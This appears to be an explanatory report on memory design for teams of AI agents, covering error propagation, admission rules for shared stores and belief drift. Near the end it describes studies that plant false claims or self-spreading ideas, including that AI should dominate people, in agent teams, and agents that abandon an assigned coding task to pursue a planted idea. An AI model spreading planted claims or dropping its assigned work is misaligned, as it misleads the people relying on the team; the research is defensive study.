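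An agent can also receive a message and act before reading it. In experiments by Paliskara and colleagues, personal assistant agents arranged a group meal or trip in which one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. In at least 94 percent of the completed orders and bookings, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order. But the request was in that agent's context when it placed the order in only 47 to 67 percent of cases, because agents often ordered before reading their messages. When the researchers reran failed attempts with Opus 5, 45.5 percent succeeded on a plain second try, compared with 73.1 percent when software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages.

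Some of the losses have little to do with memory. In a setting where researchers' agents shared a limited computing budget, Opus 5 teams achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, while the coordinator achieved 64 percent. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent.

More communication was not always better. At the clinic, Opus 5 teams whose members could not message each other scored 81.0 percent, compared with 69.5 percent for teams whose members could. The teams without messaging still shared the patients' notes and the calendar, so the result is evidence against more messaging, not for private memory. With the computing budget, where there were no such shared notes, Opus 5 teams that couldn't communicate reached only 7 percent of the best possible result.

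### What separation protects

Private memory limits how far a mistake can spread. If worker 2 misreads revenue of $41m as $14m, the error stays in worker 2's context unless worker 2 includes it in a report. In a shared store, every agent that looks up revenue could read the wrong figure and build on it.

Keeping memories separate also keeps judgments independent. Suppose three workers read the same page, and each has a 10 percent chance of misreading a figure on it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least two of them are wrong is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8 percent. If two of them instead copy the figure from the first worker's note, all three are wrong whenever the first is, so the chance rises to 10 percent and the lead learns nothing from their agreement.

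Anthropic tested a related benefit by having an agent make decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The agent had no warning of this, but the scouts' reports partly overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5 kept making the right choice about 85 percent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 percent. Overlap gives this protection only if the honest scouts report what they have seen themselves, because copies of the liar's report would not contradict it.

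Agents with separate memories can still make the same mistakes if they run on the same model. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their code branches the same name. Separate memory keeps agents from picking up errors by reading each other's conclusions, but it doesn't remove errors that come from their shared weights.

Agents working alone can also find things that a group overlooks. Anthropic had agents search open-source software for security flaws, some working alone on assigned parts of the code and others coordinating on a forum. The coordinating agents used about four times as much computing and found 266 flaws, while the independent agents found 21. But the coordinating agents missed 9 of those 21.

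The most practical reason for separate memory is confidentiality. The bank may have released the loan file on condition that only certain people see it, and a law firm may have one agent working for the buyer and another for a lender. Telling the agents to be discreet is a weak safeguard, because anything in an agent's context can end up in its output. Using software to control what each agent can read is safer.

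Agents write notes about what they read, so permissions on the original documents are not enough to protect the information in them. A stricter rule lets an agent open a note only if it has permission to read every source the note draws on. An agent without access to the loan file would then be unable to open a note that compares the two revenue figures. To apply the rule, the software needs a record of each note's sources and has to check permissions again whenever they change. *Collaborative Memory*, a 2025 paper by Alireza Rezazadeh and colleagues, proposes a memory shared by several users, with access rights that can change over time.

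Such rules have a drawback, and Hsu and Lu (2026) measured something close to it in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*. They gave four GPT models the same 18 customer-service tasks in two arrangements. In one, the agent could ask a single assistant that had all the company's information and tools. In the other, these were divided among six assistants, none of which announced what it could do or redirected a question meant for another. All four models succeeded less often with six assistants. The newest, GPT-5.6-sol, did best of the four in that arrangement, but its success rate of 65 percent was 11 points lower than with one assistant, a difference that could be chance. Real organizations usually make this easier, since a colleague who can't answer a question will often suggest someone who can.

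A team can sometimes keep a figure secret and still learn that there is a problem. Suppose the bank lets only worker 2 read the loan file and forbids it to pass on the $41m. A program with access to both figures could compare them and report to the lead only that they differ. The lead could then hold back its advice and ask the bank for permission to see more. Even this reveals something about the loan file, so the bank would have to agree to the comparison first.

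## Shared memory: repeated claims and false entries

If every agent in the company case wrote to one store and searched it before each task, the lead could find both revenue figures without asking for them, and workers wouldn't need to guess which facts to include in a short report. But a mistake in the store would reach every agent that searches it, and those agents can restate it until a single error looks like agreement among them.

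### How one misreading becomes three notes

Suppose worker 2 misreads the $41m in the loan file as $14m and saves the note "Revenue is $14m." Worker 3, which is estimating how much debt the company can carry, finds the note and writes, "With revenue of $14m, the company is near its borrowing limit." Worker 1, which is listing risks, reads worker 3's note and adds, "Low revenue (about $14m) makes the debt risky." The lead then finds three differently worded notes by three agents. Worker 2 may also find the other two notes and take them as confirmation of its own reading.

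Every agent after worker 2 acted reasonably on what it found, but nothing in the store shows that all three notes come from a single reading of one page.

Agents may also be more likely to accept a stored claim than the same claim made in conversation. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that a false claim changed models' answers far more often when the prompt attributed it to a credible outside source than when a user stated it as a belief. Claims that appeared as the output of a lookup tool were particularly influential, and agents often read a memory store through such a tool.

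The effect of repetition depends on the model. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by about one point, while GPT-5-nano's truth ratings hardly changed. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), telling several open models to consider the credibility of sources weakened their bias toward repeated claims but did not remove it.

A team can try to break the loop at admission, when it decides whether to let a claim into shared memory. To decide well, it needs to know how much evidence supports the claim.

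### What a copy is worth

Suppose a claim has a 20 percent chance of being true before anyone looks for evidence, so its odds are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. Suppose also that a source has an 80 percent chance of stating the claim if it is true and a 20 percent chance if it is false. By Bayes' rule, each independent source that states the claim multiplies its odds by 80/20, or 4.

| Evidence | Odds | Probability |
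|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| One source | 0.25 × 4 = 1 | 0.50 |
| Two independent sources | 0.25 × 4 × 4 = 4 | 0.80 |
| Three independent sources | 0.25 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16 | 0.94 |
| One source and two copies | 0.25 × 4 × 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.50 |

A copied note leaves the odds unchanged, because an agent that repeats a note will do so whether or not it is true. If the lead treats the three notes as independent, it will be 94 percent confident in a claim when its evidence supports only 50 percent confidence.

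Many cases fall in between. Suppose each of the two later agents copies the first half the time and otherwise consults its own source. Each then repeats a true claim with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 and a false one with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Each repetition therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1.5, and two repetitions bring the probability to 0.69.

Independence also depends on which mistake the team is worried about. If three workers each open the loan file and find the same figure, their agreement is good evidence that none of them misread it, but it is not evidence that the bank had the right figure.

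### A benchmark for false entries

*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces false claims from their source documents to the answers they end up in. In the live part of its Correlated Promotion Benchmark, six agents share a store for six rounds. Each round, the agents read any documents assigned to them and existing entries in the store, then propose claims to add. An admission rule decides whether to admit each claim, and all six agents can read admitted claims from the next round. The software logs every write and read. At the end, a separate model called the consumer answers a question using only the store.

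In one scenario, an agent reads on a web page that a county board has appointed Petra Kyle as its head, while another reads that it appointed Maro Dain. Two rounds later, a third agent receives an official record that confirms Kyle's appointment. All the facts are invented, so the researchers know which claims are true and which documents copy which, and no model can have learned the answer in training.

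The experiment used 100 set-ups with each of four models: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5. In each set-up, one model played all six agents and the consumer. When the store held one false entry and no true one, the consumer repeated the falsehood in 97 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the model.

The instructions came close to requiring this, since they described the entries as "vetted beliefs" and told the consumer to use nothing else. The result is therefore little evidence of how gullible agents are when they can open the original document. It does show that an agent that can read only the store provides no second check, so false entries have to be caught before they are admitted.

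A competing true entry did much to protect the consumer from a false one. With one of each in the store, the consumer gave only the false answer in 15 percent of 160 cases and both answers in another 29 percent. The false answer appeared, alone or with the true one, in 60 percent of Qwen's replies but only 16 percent of Opus 5's. The protection seemed to weaken as false entries accumulated. With at least three beside a true one, the consumer gave only the false answer 42 percent of the time, though there were only 24 cases. All the evidence on competing entries comes from scenarios like the one about the county board, in which an official record eventually settles the matter.

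### Six rules for letting claims in

The benchmark compares several admission rules, of which six show the main options:

- **Share all** admits every claim.
- **Majority vote** weighs the cited sources for and against a claim. One source in favor is enough if nothing visible contradicts it.
- **Source independence** requires two supporting sources, after merging those with nearly the same wording.
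- **Source type** admits a claim if a recent official document supports it and nothing contradicts it.
- **Model judge** leaves the decision to a language model, which sees the claim, its sources and the store.
- **Perfect knowledge of copying** is the independence rule with the true record of which document copies which. No real team would have this.

Li and colleagues tested how the rules handle copies by giving one agent two documents in the same round, a false claim and a copy of it. The copy was either word for word, reworded, or reworded and labelled as an official record.

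| Rule | False answers, all set-ups | Right answers, all set-ups | False answers after an exact copy | After a reworded copy | After a reworded copy labelled official |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share all | 32–47% | 65–77% | 95% | 85% | 85% |
| Majority vote | 34–45% | 62–77% | 88% | 85% | 78% |
| Model judge | 19–45% | 40–78% | 63% | 67% | 73% |
| Source independence | 11–18% | 17% | 0% | 68% | 75% |
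| Source type | 6–9% | 58–65% | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Perfect knowledge of copying | Not run | Not run | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The ranges cover the four models. Right answers are a share of the set-ups that had a true answer.

Majority voting did little good. With Llama, it rejected 89 percent of false claims, but the consumer's rate of false answers fell only from 47 to 45 percent. Llama's agents restated the same falsehoods many times, and one accepted version was enough to mislead the consumer.

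The independence rule stopped every exact copy but let most reworded ones through, because it detects copies by their wording. It also rejected true claims that had only one source. Overall, it admitted 12 to 31 percent of false claims and 5 to 13 percent of true ones. In the company case, it would reject the correct figure of $41m because only one document contains it.

Checking the type of source worked best across the whole benchmark, but it depends on sources being labeled correctly. A false claim labeled as an official record was accepted about as easily as under the other rules. The rule also did well partly because the scenarios often backed the true claim with an official document. When the facts came without one, the rule produced no right answers.

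Model judges varied most. Qwen's judge accepted every claim. Opus 5's judge rejected about half the false claims, but also more than half the true ones.

Given perfect knowledge of who copied whom, the rule rejected every false claim supported only by a copy, but it also rejected true claims with the same support. When the second source was independent, the rule admitted 95 percent of false claims and 90 percent of true ones. Each of these two percentages comes from only 20 set-ups, but the reason for them is general. A team that knows who copied whom can count its independent sources, but two independent sources can both be wrong.

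A real team can prevent some false answers by comparing the meaning of claims instead of their wording. When software merged claims that implied each other, false answers fell to 10 percent after reworded copies and 15 percent after reworded copies labelled official. Asking agents to report their own copying is less promising. Agents were told to name any stored entry that a claim relied on, but Qwen's agents never did.

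Li and colleagues also tried two existing tools. Mem0, a memory store that merges duplicates, mostly combined new false claims with existing false entries, so the store had fewer duplicates but was no more accurate. A consistency check called A-MemGuard rejected between 0 and 18 percent of false claims. With Opus 5, it rejected about half of all claims but none of the false ones, because each false claim had a supporting document.

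### How much the loop contributes

The story of worker 2's note suggests that false memories come mainly from agents reading each other's entries. Li and colleagues tested this in 60 of the set-ups by stopping the agents from reading the store. They still admitted every claim and let the consumer keep reading the store.

When Opus 5's agents could not read the store, they proposed 2.2 claims per set-up instead of 8.3, so about three-quarters of their output had depended on reading it. But the number of false entries fell only from 28 to 27, and with Qwen it stayed at 33. The consumer's rate of false answers fell slightly, from 27 to 23 percent for Opus 5 and from 30 to 25 percent for Qwen.

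In these runs, the falsehoods came from the documents, and the loop repeated errors that were already there. This weakens the case for blaming the loop but doesn't settle the matter. When a team admits every claim, more agreement can't make a false one more likely to get in. Repetition should matter most under rules that count supporters, but the researchers did not run those with reading switched off. Six rounds may also be too few to show the loop's full effect, since an error can persist and spread over many sessions.

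The practical lesson for the firm is to check a claim before it first enters shared memory. A rule that has another worker check the $14m figure against the loan file is more useful than one that stops worker 3 from repeating it.

### Nine judges, about two votes

Agents can make the same mistake without reading each other's notes, so their agreement is weaker evidence, even when they run on different models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven developers. For each of 1,000 items, the models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen.

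The number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth is

effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

where *r* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. If *r* is 0, nine judges are worth nine votes, and if it is 1 they are worth one. Kohli found an *r* of 0.391, which gives 9 ÷ 4.128, or 2.18 votes. At that level of correlation, no number of extra judges could bring the total above about 2.6.

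The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, barely ahead of its best member at 71.8 percent. If the judges had had the same individual error rates but made their mistakes independently, the majority would have been right about 94 percent of the time. Better ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11 percent of that shortfall. Even unanimous verdicts were wrong in about one case in eleven.

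Some of these errors are debatable, because a third of the items were the ones people disagreed on most. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. But the panel was also worth only 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes on three other sets of questions, including one where it was right 89 percent of the time. In the earlier arithmetic, two independent sources would raise the probability of the claim from 20 to 80 percent, while nine would make it almost certain. Agents in a team that runs on copies of one model are probably even less independent of each other than a panel of models from seven developers.

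### Counting sources instead of notes

A team can also leave the notes in the store and correct for copying when an agent reads them. Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory Majority*, propose a method, CAMA, that sorts retrieved notes into groups, each representing one underlying piece of evidence. A trained model estimates how strongly each note belongs to each group, using the question, the content of the notes and any record of where they came from. The groups depend on the question, because two notes from the same loan file are separate evidence if one concerns revenue and the other the interest rate.

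CAMA then estimates the number of independent sources:

effective sources = 1 ÷ (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …)

Here *p* is each group's share of the evidence. A group's strength comes from its best-matching note, so more copies don't increase it. Suppose three notes repeat $48m from the annual report and one gives $41m from the loan file. A majority vote would choose $48m, three to one. CAMA puts the notes in two groups of equal strength, so *p* is 0.5 for each and there are 1 ÷ (0.25 + 0.25) = 2 sources. It weights each group by its estimated reliability before choosing a figure. If there seems to be too little evidence, it can search again or trace a note back to the one it came from, up to three times.

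In tests with planted copies, CAMA gave the right answer in 71.2 percent of cases where copies of a wrong answer outnumbered the right one, compared with 60.7 percent for the best existing method and 33.5 percent for majority voting. CAMA's score fell to 48.2 percent without the grouping step, but only to 63.4 percent without the record of where notes came from, so the method still works, though less well, when that record is missing.

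Lin and colleagues made the copies themselves by paraphrasing and summarizing notes, and trained CAMA on questions with known answers. Copies in a real store could be harder to spot, for example when worker 3 turns a revenue figure into a remark about borrowing limits. A wrong answer can also go back into the store as a new note, and the method has no special safeguard against that.

### Conflicting writes and stale reads

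Notes can mislead even when each was accurate when written. Suppose worker 3 reads $48m at 9:00 and starts a valuation. At 9:05 worker 2 corrects the entry to $41m, and at 9:10 worker 3 saves a valuation based on the old figure. Engineers call this a stale read. Writes can also conflict, as when two agents rewrite the same block of Letta's shared memory and the later version replaces the earlier one.

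Designers of distributed systems, in which many computers work on shared data, have dealt with both problems for decades. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue that agent teams face the same problems because agents also work at the same time, see only part of the situation, depend on messages and sometimes fail. They tested teams of up to five agents on sets of 20 linked programming tasks. Some teams had their tasks assigned in advance, and others divided the work themselves.

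Agents in the self-organizing teams edited the same file at the same time, replaced files that a teammate had finished, and started tasks before the earlier steps were done. These teams had a median of 19 failed tests, against 4 for teams with assigned tasks. At the median, they also took about 14 percent longer than a single agent, while teams with assigned tasks were faster than a single agent. The self-organizing teams coped better when one agent was slow, because a teammate could pick up its work. Letting only one designated agent change each entry in a store would prevent many conflicts, but other agents would have to wait for that agent.

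For ordinary computers, a consistency model specifies when and in what order one processor's changes become visible to the others. *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (2026) pointed out in March that agent memory had no equivalent. By June, *Always-On Agents* (2026) could cite one, a set of machine-checked definitions by Khan. Such rules govern what an agent sees when it reads the store. They have no effect if worker 3 read the old figure ten minutes ago and doesn't read the store again, because the old figure is still in its context.

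Safeguards in the store can also interfere with each other. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service that marks old entries as outdated when a new one contradicts them. A filter first rejects near-duplicates. A correction often differs from the entry it corrects by a single figure, so the filter can reject it before it reaches the contradiction check.

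The order of claims also matters within a team. Li and colleagues did ten pairs of runs with each model, reversing the order of two claims within each pair and admitting everything to memory. The number of true or false entries changed in none of the pairs with Qwen, six with Gemma and all ten with Llama.

When claims conflict, many systems keep the most recent one. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) instead scores each claim as the average of its recency, the quality of its evidence and its author's record on the subject. If two scores are within 0.05 of each other, the software stores both claims and continues to use the old one.

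Suppose the $48m note is a day old and cites the annual report. With the default settings, it scores 0.5 for recency, 0.75 for citing a document and 0.5 for coming from an agent with no record, an average of 0.58. A new note gives $41m without citing anything. It scores 1 for recency, 0.3 for evidence and 0.5 for its author, an average of 0.60, and the store keeps both notes. If the new note cites the loan file, its average rises to 0.75 and it replaces the old one. That seems wrong here, because reading the loan file a day later doesn't make its figure more accurate.

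On a synthetic test, this method picked a wrong claim over an available right one in 12.7 percent of its decisions, compared with 23.3 percent for a rule that always accepts the latest write. But it decided only 58 percent of cases, while the latest-write rule decided 97 percent. If undecided cases count as failures, this method was right 39.9 percent of the time and the latest-write rule 56.8 percent. Which is better depends on whether someone will review the undecided cases.

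### Tencent's Team Memory

Companies already sell shared memory, and some open-source tools include it. In August 2026 Tencent released a beta version of Team Memory, which lets a group of people and their agents use the same material. According to Tencent Cloud's *TencentDB Agent Memory Tops 20,000 GitHub Stars in 90 Days* (2026), Team Memory turns conversations into searchable memories, documents into a wiki, code into a map of how its parts connect, and finished work into reusable procedures. Each item has an owner, a version, a status and a usage history.

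Kerner (2026) explains in *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team* that new items are private until their owner shares them with the whole team or with particular users, roles or agents. Sharing is a form of admission, and Tencent Cloud gives the example of a troubleshooting procedure that a team reviews before sharing. But permission to read an item doesn't mean the item is correct. Kerner found nothing in the documentation about correcting or retiring a fact that other agents have already used, or about what happens when two agents' memories conflict.

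In the company case, the private default would keep others from seeing worker 2's $14m figure until somebody chose to share it. After that, the usage history could help the firm trace who had read it, but only once a person had noticed the mistake. The wiki might also make sources harder to count. If an agent finds $41m both in the loan file and on a wiki page that software wrote from that file, it still has only one source. Tencent may have filled some of these gaps since the beta came out.

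### Refusing falsehoods and refusing truths

How strict admission should be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose that admitting a false claim does four times as much harm as refusing a true one. If *p* is the probability that a claim is true, admitting it is worthwhile when *p* is greater than 4 × (1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above 0.8. This rule admits a claim with three independent sources, at 0.94, and refuses a claim with one source and two copies, at 0.50.

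But worker 2's correct reading of $41m would also have only one source and a probability of 0.50. No threshold can admit that reading and reject a copied falsehood with the same support. The team needs better evidence, such as a second worker opening the loan file, which takes time and computing.

Keeping a true claim out of shared memory can do more harm than just leaving a gap. In the Correlated Promotion Benchmark, a true entry beside a false one cut the share of purely false answers from 98 to 15 percent. A strict rule that rejects the true entry but admits the false one removes that protection.

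Teams can avoid some of these choices by sending doubtful claims to a person. *When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) describes a system called GovMem that does this. It groups observations that share a prompt, a tool or an earlier source, looks for evidence against each claim, and checks where the claim applies. Then it admits the claim, rejects it or asks for review.

In a synthetic test, 59.7 percent of the entries admitted by counting repetitions alone should have been rejected. GovMem reduced this to 4.0 percent and still admitted 96 percent of the good claims. But the test cases were built around the signals GovMem checks for. On 120 candidate memories from the researchers' own projects, GovMem relied much more on people.

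| Method | Admitted entries that were bad | Good claims admitted automatically | Candidates sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check sources and scope | 37.1% | 98.5% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 9.7% | 97.0% | 37.5% |
| Review everything not independent | 3.3% | 88.1% | 49.2% |
| GovMem | 3.2% | 44.8% | 69.2% |

A simple rule that sends a person every claim that lacks independent support was as safe as GovMem on these cases and needed less review. Qi and colleagues accept this and present GovMem more as a way to study the problem than as a finished product.

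Two human reviewers also examined 133 candidate memories from public records of coding agents. None was safe to admit automatically. Eleven had already passed an automatic verification check, but the supposed proof was usually routine output from a testing tool, a list of files or an agent's account of its own debugging. The 133 were chosen as difficult or important cases, so ordinary candidates would probably do better. The reviewers gave the same verdict on only 59 percent of them, mostly because they disagreed about whether to reject a claim or investigate it further. This suggests that human review is also an imperfect standard.

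Writing entries that claim less reduces the conflict between the two kinds of mistake. "The loan file gives revenue of $41m" is true if the worker read the file correctly, and another worker can check it by opening the page. "Revenue is $41m" is true only if the bank is also right and the period matches. Even if the store lists both figures with their sources, the lead still has to decide which one to use for the price.

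## How a team's beliefs drift over time

Suppose the firm's agents work on the purchase for two weeks. On the first day, worker 2 notes that the company's largest customer "may renew" its contract. A few days later, a summary in the shared store lists renewal as "likely", and by the second week the lead's draft advice counts the customer's payments as secure. Nobody has heard from the customer or opened a new document, but each agent has restated an earlier note a little more firmly.

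Belief drift is a change in what a team believes that new first-hand evidence doesn't explain. Evidence is first-hand if an agent reads it in an original document, measures it, or hears it from someone in a position to know. Another agent's note about the document doesn't count. Drift can affect what the team stores, asserts or acts on. For example, a stored note might still contain "may renew" while the team's advice treats the renewal as certain.

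### What is and isn't drift

| Kind of change | In the contract example | Why it isn't drift |
|---|---|---|
| Justified updating | The customer writes to confirm the renewal, and the team becomes confident | New first-hand evidence explains the change |
| A single error passed on | Worker 2 misreads "may not renew" as "may renew", and the lead copies the note | The claim was wrong from the start and has stayed the same |
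| An out-of-date fact | The customer renewed in March and cancelled in June, but the store still lists the contract as renewed | The world changed and the belief didn't |
| A changed goal | The firm asks for the best case for buying, so the advice stresses the renewal | The instructions changed, not the belief |

A single error can cause drift if agents treat each other's copies of it as confirmation. The team then becomes more confident without new evidence, which is drift even if the wording of the belief never changes.

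Reasoning from documents the team already has is harder to classify. Suppose worker 3 compares the contract with the customer's published budget and concludes that renewal is unlikely. This is better treated as updating than as drift, since each step leads back to something an agent read. Drift can also end in a true belief. If the customer renews, the lead, who was confident of renewal, will have been right by luck.

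### Reading the same entry again and again

In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot described a simple model of how opinions in a group change. Each member assigns a probability to a claim, then in every round replaces it with a weighted average of its own and the others' probabilities.

Suppose an agent gives a claim a probability of 0.2, and a false entry in the store presents the claim as certain, which is a probability of 1. Every time the agent reads the entry, it gives half its weight to it:

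new belief = 0.5 × old belief + 0.5 × 1

The agent's confidence rises from 0.2 to 0.6, then to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. After four readings it is nearly certain, with no new evidence, because it counts the same entry again each time.

Giving the entry less weight only slows this down. With a weight of one tenth, the agent still passes 0.95 after 27 readings. Going back to the original document changes where its belief settles. If the agent gives a quarter of its weight to the false entry and a quarter to a document that shows the claim to be false, its belief settles at 0.5.

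Unlike the averaging model, language models don't keep a probability for each claim and average it. An agent might reject the entry outright, notice that it has read the entry before, open the source, or lose its earlier opinion when its context is reset. The averaging model also can't produce exaggeration, because a weighted average never falls outside the range of the numbers it averages. It can describe a team that grows more confident in "the customer will renew", but not one that turns "may renew" into "has signed for five years".

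### Adoption, coverage and lock-in

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that is closer to how agent teams work and follows one false claim. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states the claim or depends on it, so an agent that mentions the claim to reject it doesn't count. Coverage is the average probability of adoption across the team. The team has reached "false consensus" when coverage rises above a chosen threshold and stays there for a set number of rounds.

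In each round, every agent that holds the claim has a chance β of passing it to each agent that reads its output. If *n* of the agents it reads hold the claim, the chance that an agent adopts it is

1 − (1 − β)^*n*

When Xie and colleagues fitted this model to teams in which agents broadcast to each other, β was 0.37. An agent with one such source therefore has a 37 percent chance of adopting the claim, and an agent with three has a 75 percent chance. Agents can also drop the claim, with probability δ per round. The fitted values of δ were between 0 and 0.025, so agents that had adopted the error almost never dropped it.

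A small error grows at first if β × ρ is greater than δ, where ρ (the spectral radius) is a number calculated from the map of who reads whom. If everyone in a team reads everyone else, ρ is the number of agents minus one. Suppose β is 0.1 and δ is 0.3. In a pair of agents, ρ is 1, so β × ρ is 0.1 and the error fades. In a team of six, ρ is 5, so β × ρ is 0.5 and the error spreads. However, in a one-way chain, where each agent reads only the one before it, ρ is zero, yet an error can still travel from the first agent to the last. Xie and colleagues treat the rule as a rough guide, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

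To test how errors spread, researchers planted an outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions, in six frameworks for building agent teams. In five of the six, every agent adopted it, even in some teams that had a reviewer. In two frameworks with a lead, an error that began with the lead reached the whole team, while one that began with a worker reached only 9.7 percent of the team in one framework and 15.9 percent in the other. A firm with limited time for checking should therefore spend it on what the lead believes.

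How the error was presented mattered even more. False claims inserted as plain messages seldom reached the final result, but when the same kind of claim looked like company policy, it reached the final result at least 85 percent of the time in five of the six frameworks.

Xie and colleagues' defense is a program that sits between the agents and splits each message into separate claims. It sends back any claim that contradicts a record of confirmed ones, and it can check uncertain claims before passing them on. The version that used the fewest tokens kept the error out of the final result in 89 percent of runs. The strictest version kept it out in 94 percent but used about 2.7 times as many tokens per usable result. Asking agents to review their own work kept it out in 32 percent. When the program could detect false claims but not block them, only 3.1 percent of runs were free of the error,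 barely more than with no defense. However, the program could consult a knowledge base that the researchers had built, and a firm studying an unfamiliar company has no equivalent.

Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to reverse the longer they last. This is plausible, but their evidence is a count of the rounds the error had contaminated before someone stepped in, and that count would rise with any delay.

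### Invented claims that outlast their source

*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracked 540 invented claims through small networks of agents. Some were plausible, such as a pop group gaining a new member. Others were far-fetched or impossible, including claims about a 20,000-year-old electronic computer and the largest prime number.

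Each network had six agents. One, the fabricator, had instructions to promote the claim, and the other five judged it for themselves. In each of ten rounds, each agent searched a simulated web open to all six, read messages from its neighbors, stated whether it accepted the claim, and then updated its private memory. Any agent that accepted the claim also published an article supporting it, which the others could find in the next round.

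The ten models accepted at most 9.1 percent of the claims when asked about them with no other information. After ten rounds in a network, acceptance ranged from 33.7 to 96.0 percent, with Qwen3-32B the highest. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 35.1 percent, Claude Opus 5 39.9 percent and GPT-5.5 50.4 percent. Yu and colleagues tested three network shapes (all agents connected, a tree and two communities), but for most models the shape had little effect on how many agents accepted the claim in the end.

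Acceptance also persisted after the fabricator was gone. In tests with two small models, Yu and colleagues removed the fabricator at round 5 and let the other agents continue. By round 10, acceptance had changed by less than one percentage point at every level of plausibility.

A further test suggests that most of the effect came from reading the fabricator's articles, which were still on the web after it had gone, rather than from a false belief sustaining itself. Yu and colleagues switched the sources of information on and off for the small model Qwen3-8B. Acceptance was 85.0 percent with web search alone, about the same as with search, conversation and memory together. It was 27.5 percent with conversation alone and 6.6 percent with memory alone. When only the fabricator could publish, acceptance was still 83.1 percent. Li and colleagues' shared store also got most of its false entries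 from documents.

Accepting the plausible claims was not unreasonable, since the only web articles that mentioned the invented person or product supported them. The same reason doesn't justify accepting the impossible claims, but the four Qwen models still accepted 82.4 percent of them on average.

The quality of the false articles probably mattered too. With the same network shape, Opus 5 agents accepted 10.0 percent of a sample of 100 claims when the weaker Qwen3-8B played the fabricator, and 47.2 percent of the full set when another Opus 5 did.

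Yu and colleagues then tried to prevent or correct the false beliefs, again with Qwen3-8B.

| Measure | Acceptance at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 84.4% |
| Labels marking the genuine web pages as official | 83.4% |
| A reminder to think independently and judge the evidence | 79.7% |
| Articles refuting the claim, from round 6 | 57.1% |
| A correction sent to every agent, from round 6 | 27.8% |

The correction worked best, even though it came after the claim had spread. But correcting a claim requires someone to know which claim is false, and more than a quarter of the agents still accepted the false claim afterwards.

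An earlier benchmark study, *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (Xu, An and colleagues, ICLR 2026), tested 13 models on 4,838 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered alone, and then again after other agents had argued for a particular wrong answer. In some tests, the model answered right after the discussion. In others, it first wrote a short summary of its conclusions and answered later using only that summary.

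Discussion with ordinary peers turned 27.4 percent of GPT-5's right answers into wrong ones. When GPT-5 answered later from its summary, the figure was 3.0 percent. The delayed effect was smaller than the immediate one in 12 of the 13 models, but in Llama-3.1-8B it rose from 61.7 to 85.1 percent. Writing a false belief into memory can entrench it, but doesn't always. Defenses such as telling agents to examine their sources and giving models extra training reduced the effect by 74.4 percent on average.

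The two studies measure different things. In Xu and colleagues' study, models often had the right answer but abandoned it under pressure from agents whose position was fixed in advance. Yu and colleagues' study involved things that didn't exist, so the models had no prior knowledge of them, and most of the agents were free to change their positions.

### Evidence that teams can resist

A team with one misinformed member often still gets the right answer, possibly because discussion corrects errors. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, using teams of three agents, none of them instructed to deceive. One, two or all three agents read a false passage about the question. The researchers compared these discussions with majority votes among three copies of the model that had read the same passages but never talked.

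With one misinformed agent, discussion was never significantly better than the silent vote. On moral questions it was 7 to 12 percentage points worse, because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded the others when a vote would have overruled it. The team's apparent resistance to misinformation came from the two agents that hadn't read the passage.

When most of the team was misinformed, discussion raised accuracy by up to 24 points over the silent vote for two of the three models. On a commonsense test, true information also spread better than false information. One agent with a true passage gave the team 48 to 81 percent of the benefit of informing all three, while one agent with a false passage did only 25 to 28 percent of the damage of misinforming all three. The discussions used passages that two other models had judged to be misleading, so everyday mistakes may do less harm.

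Misinformed agents had more influence because they disagreed with their teammates more often, which gave them more chances to change someone's mind. In any one disagreement, they were no more likely than other agents to persuade a teammate.

Newer models also resist some ideas well. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that prompt agents to spread them. They planted such ideas in one of six agents working on a shared coding project, and counted another agent as converted only if its memory file clearly promoted the idea. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 all resisted the idea that AI should dominate people, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash did not. Harmless ideas spread more easily. Enthusiasm for protecting whales spread throughout a team of Haiku 4.5 agents, which dropped their coding task and began planning software to translate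 whale calls.

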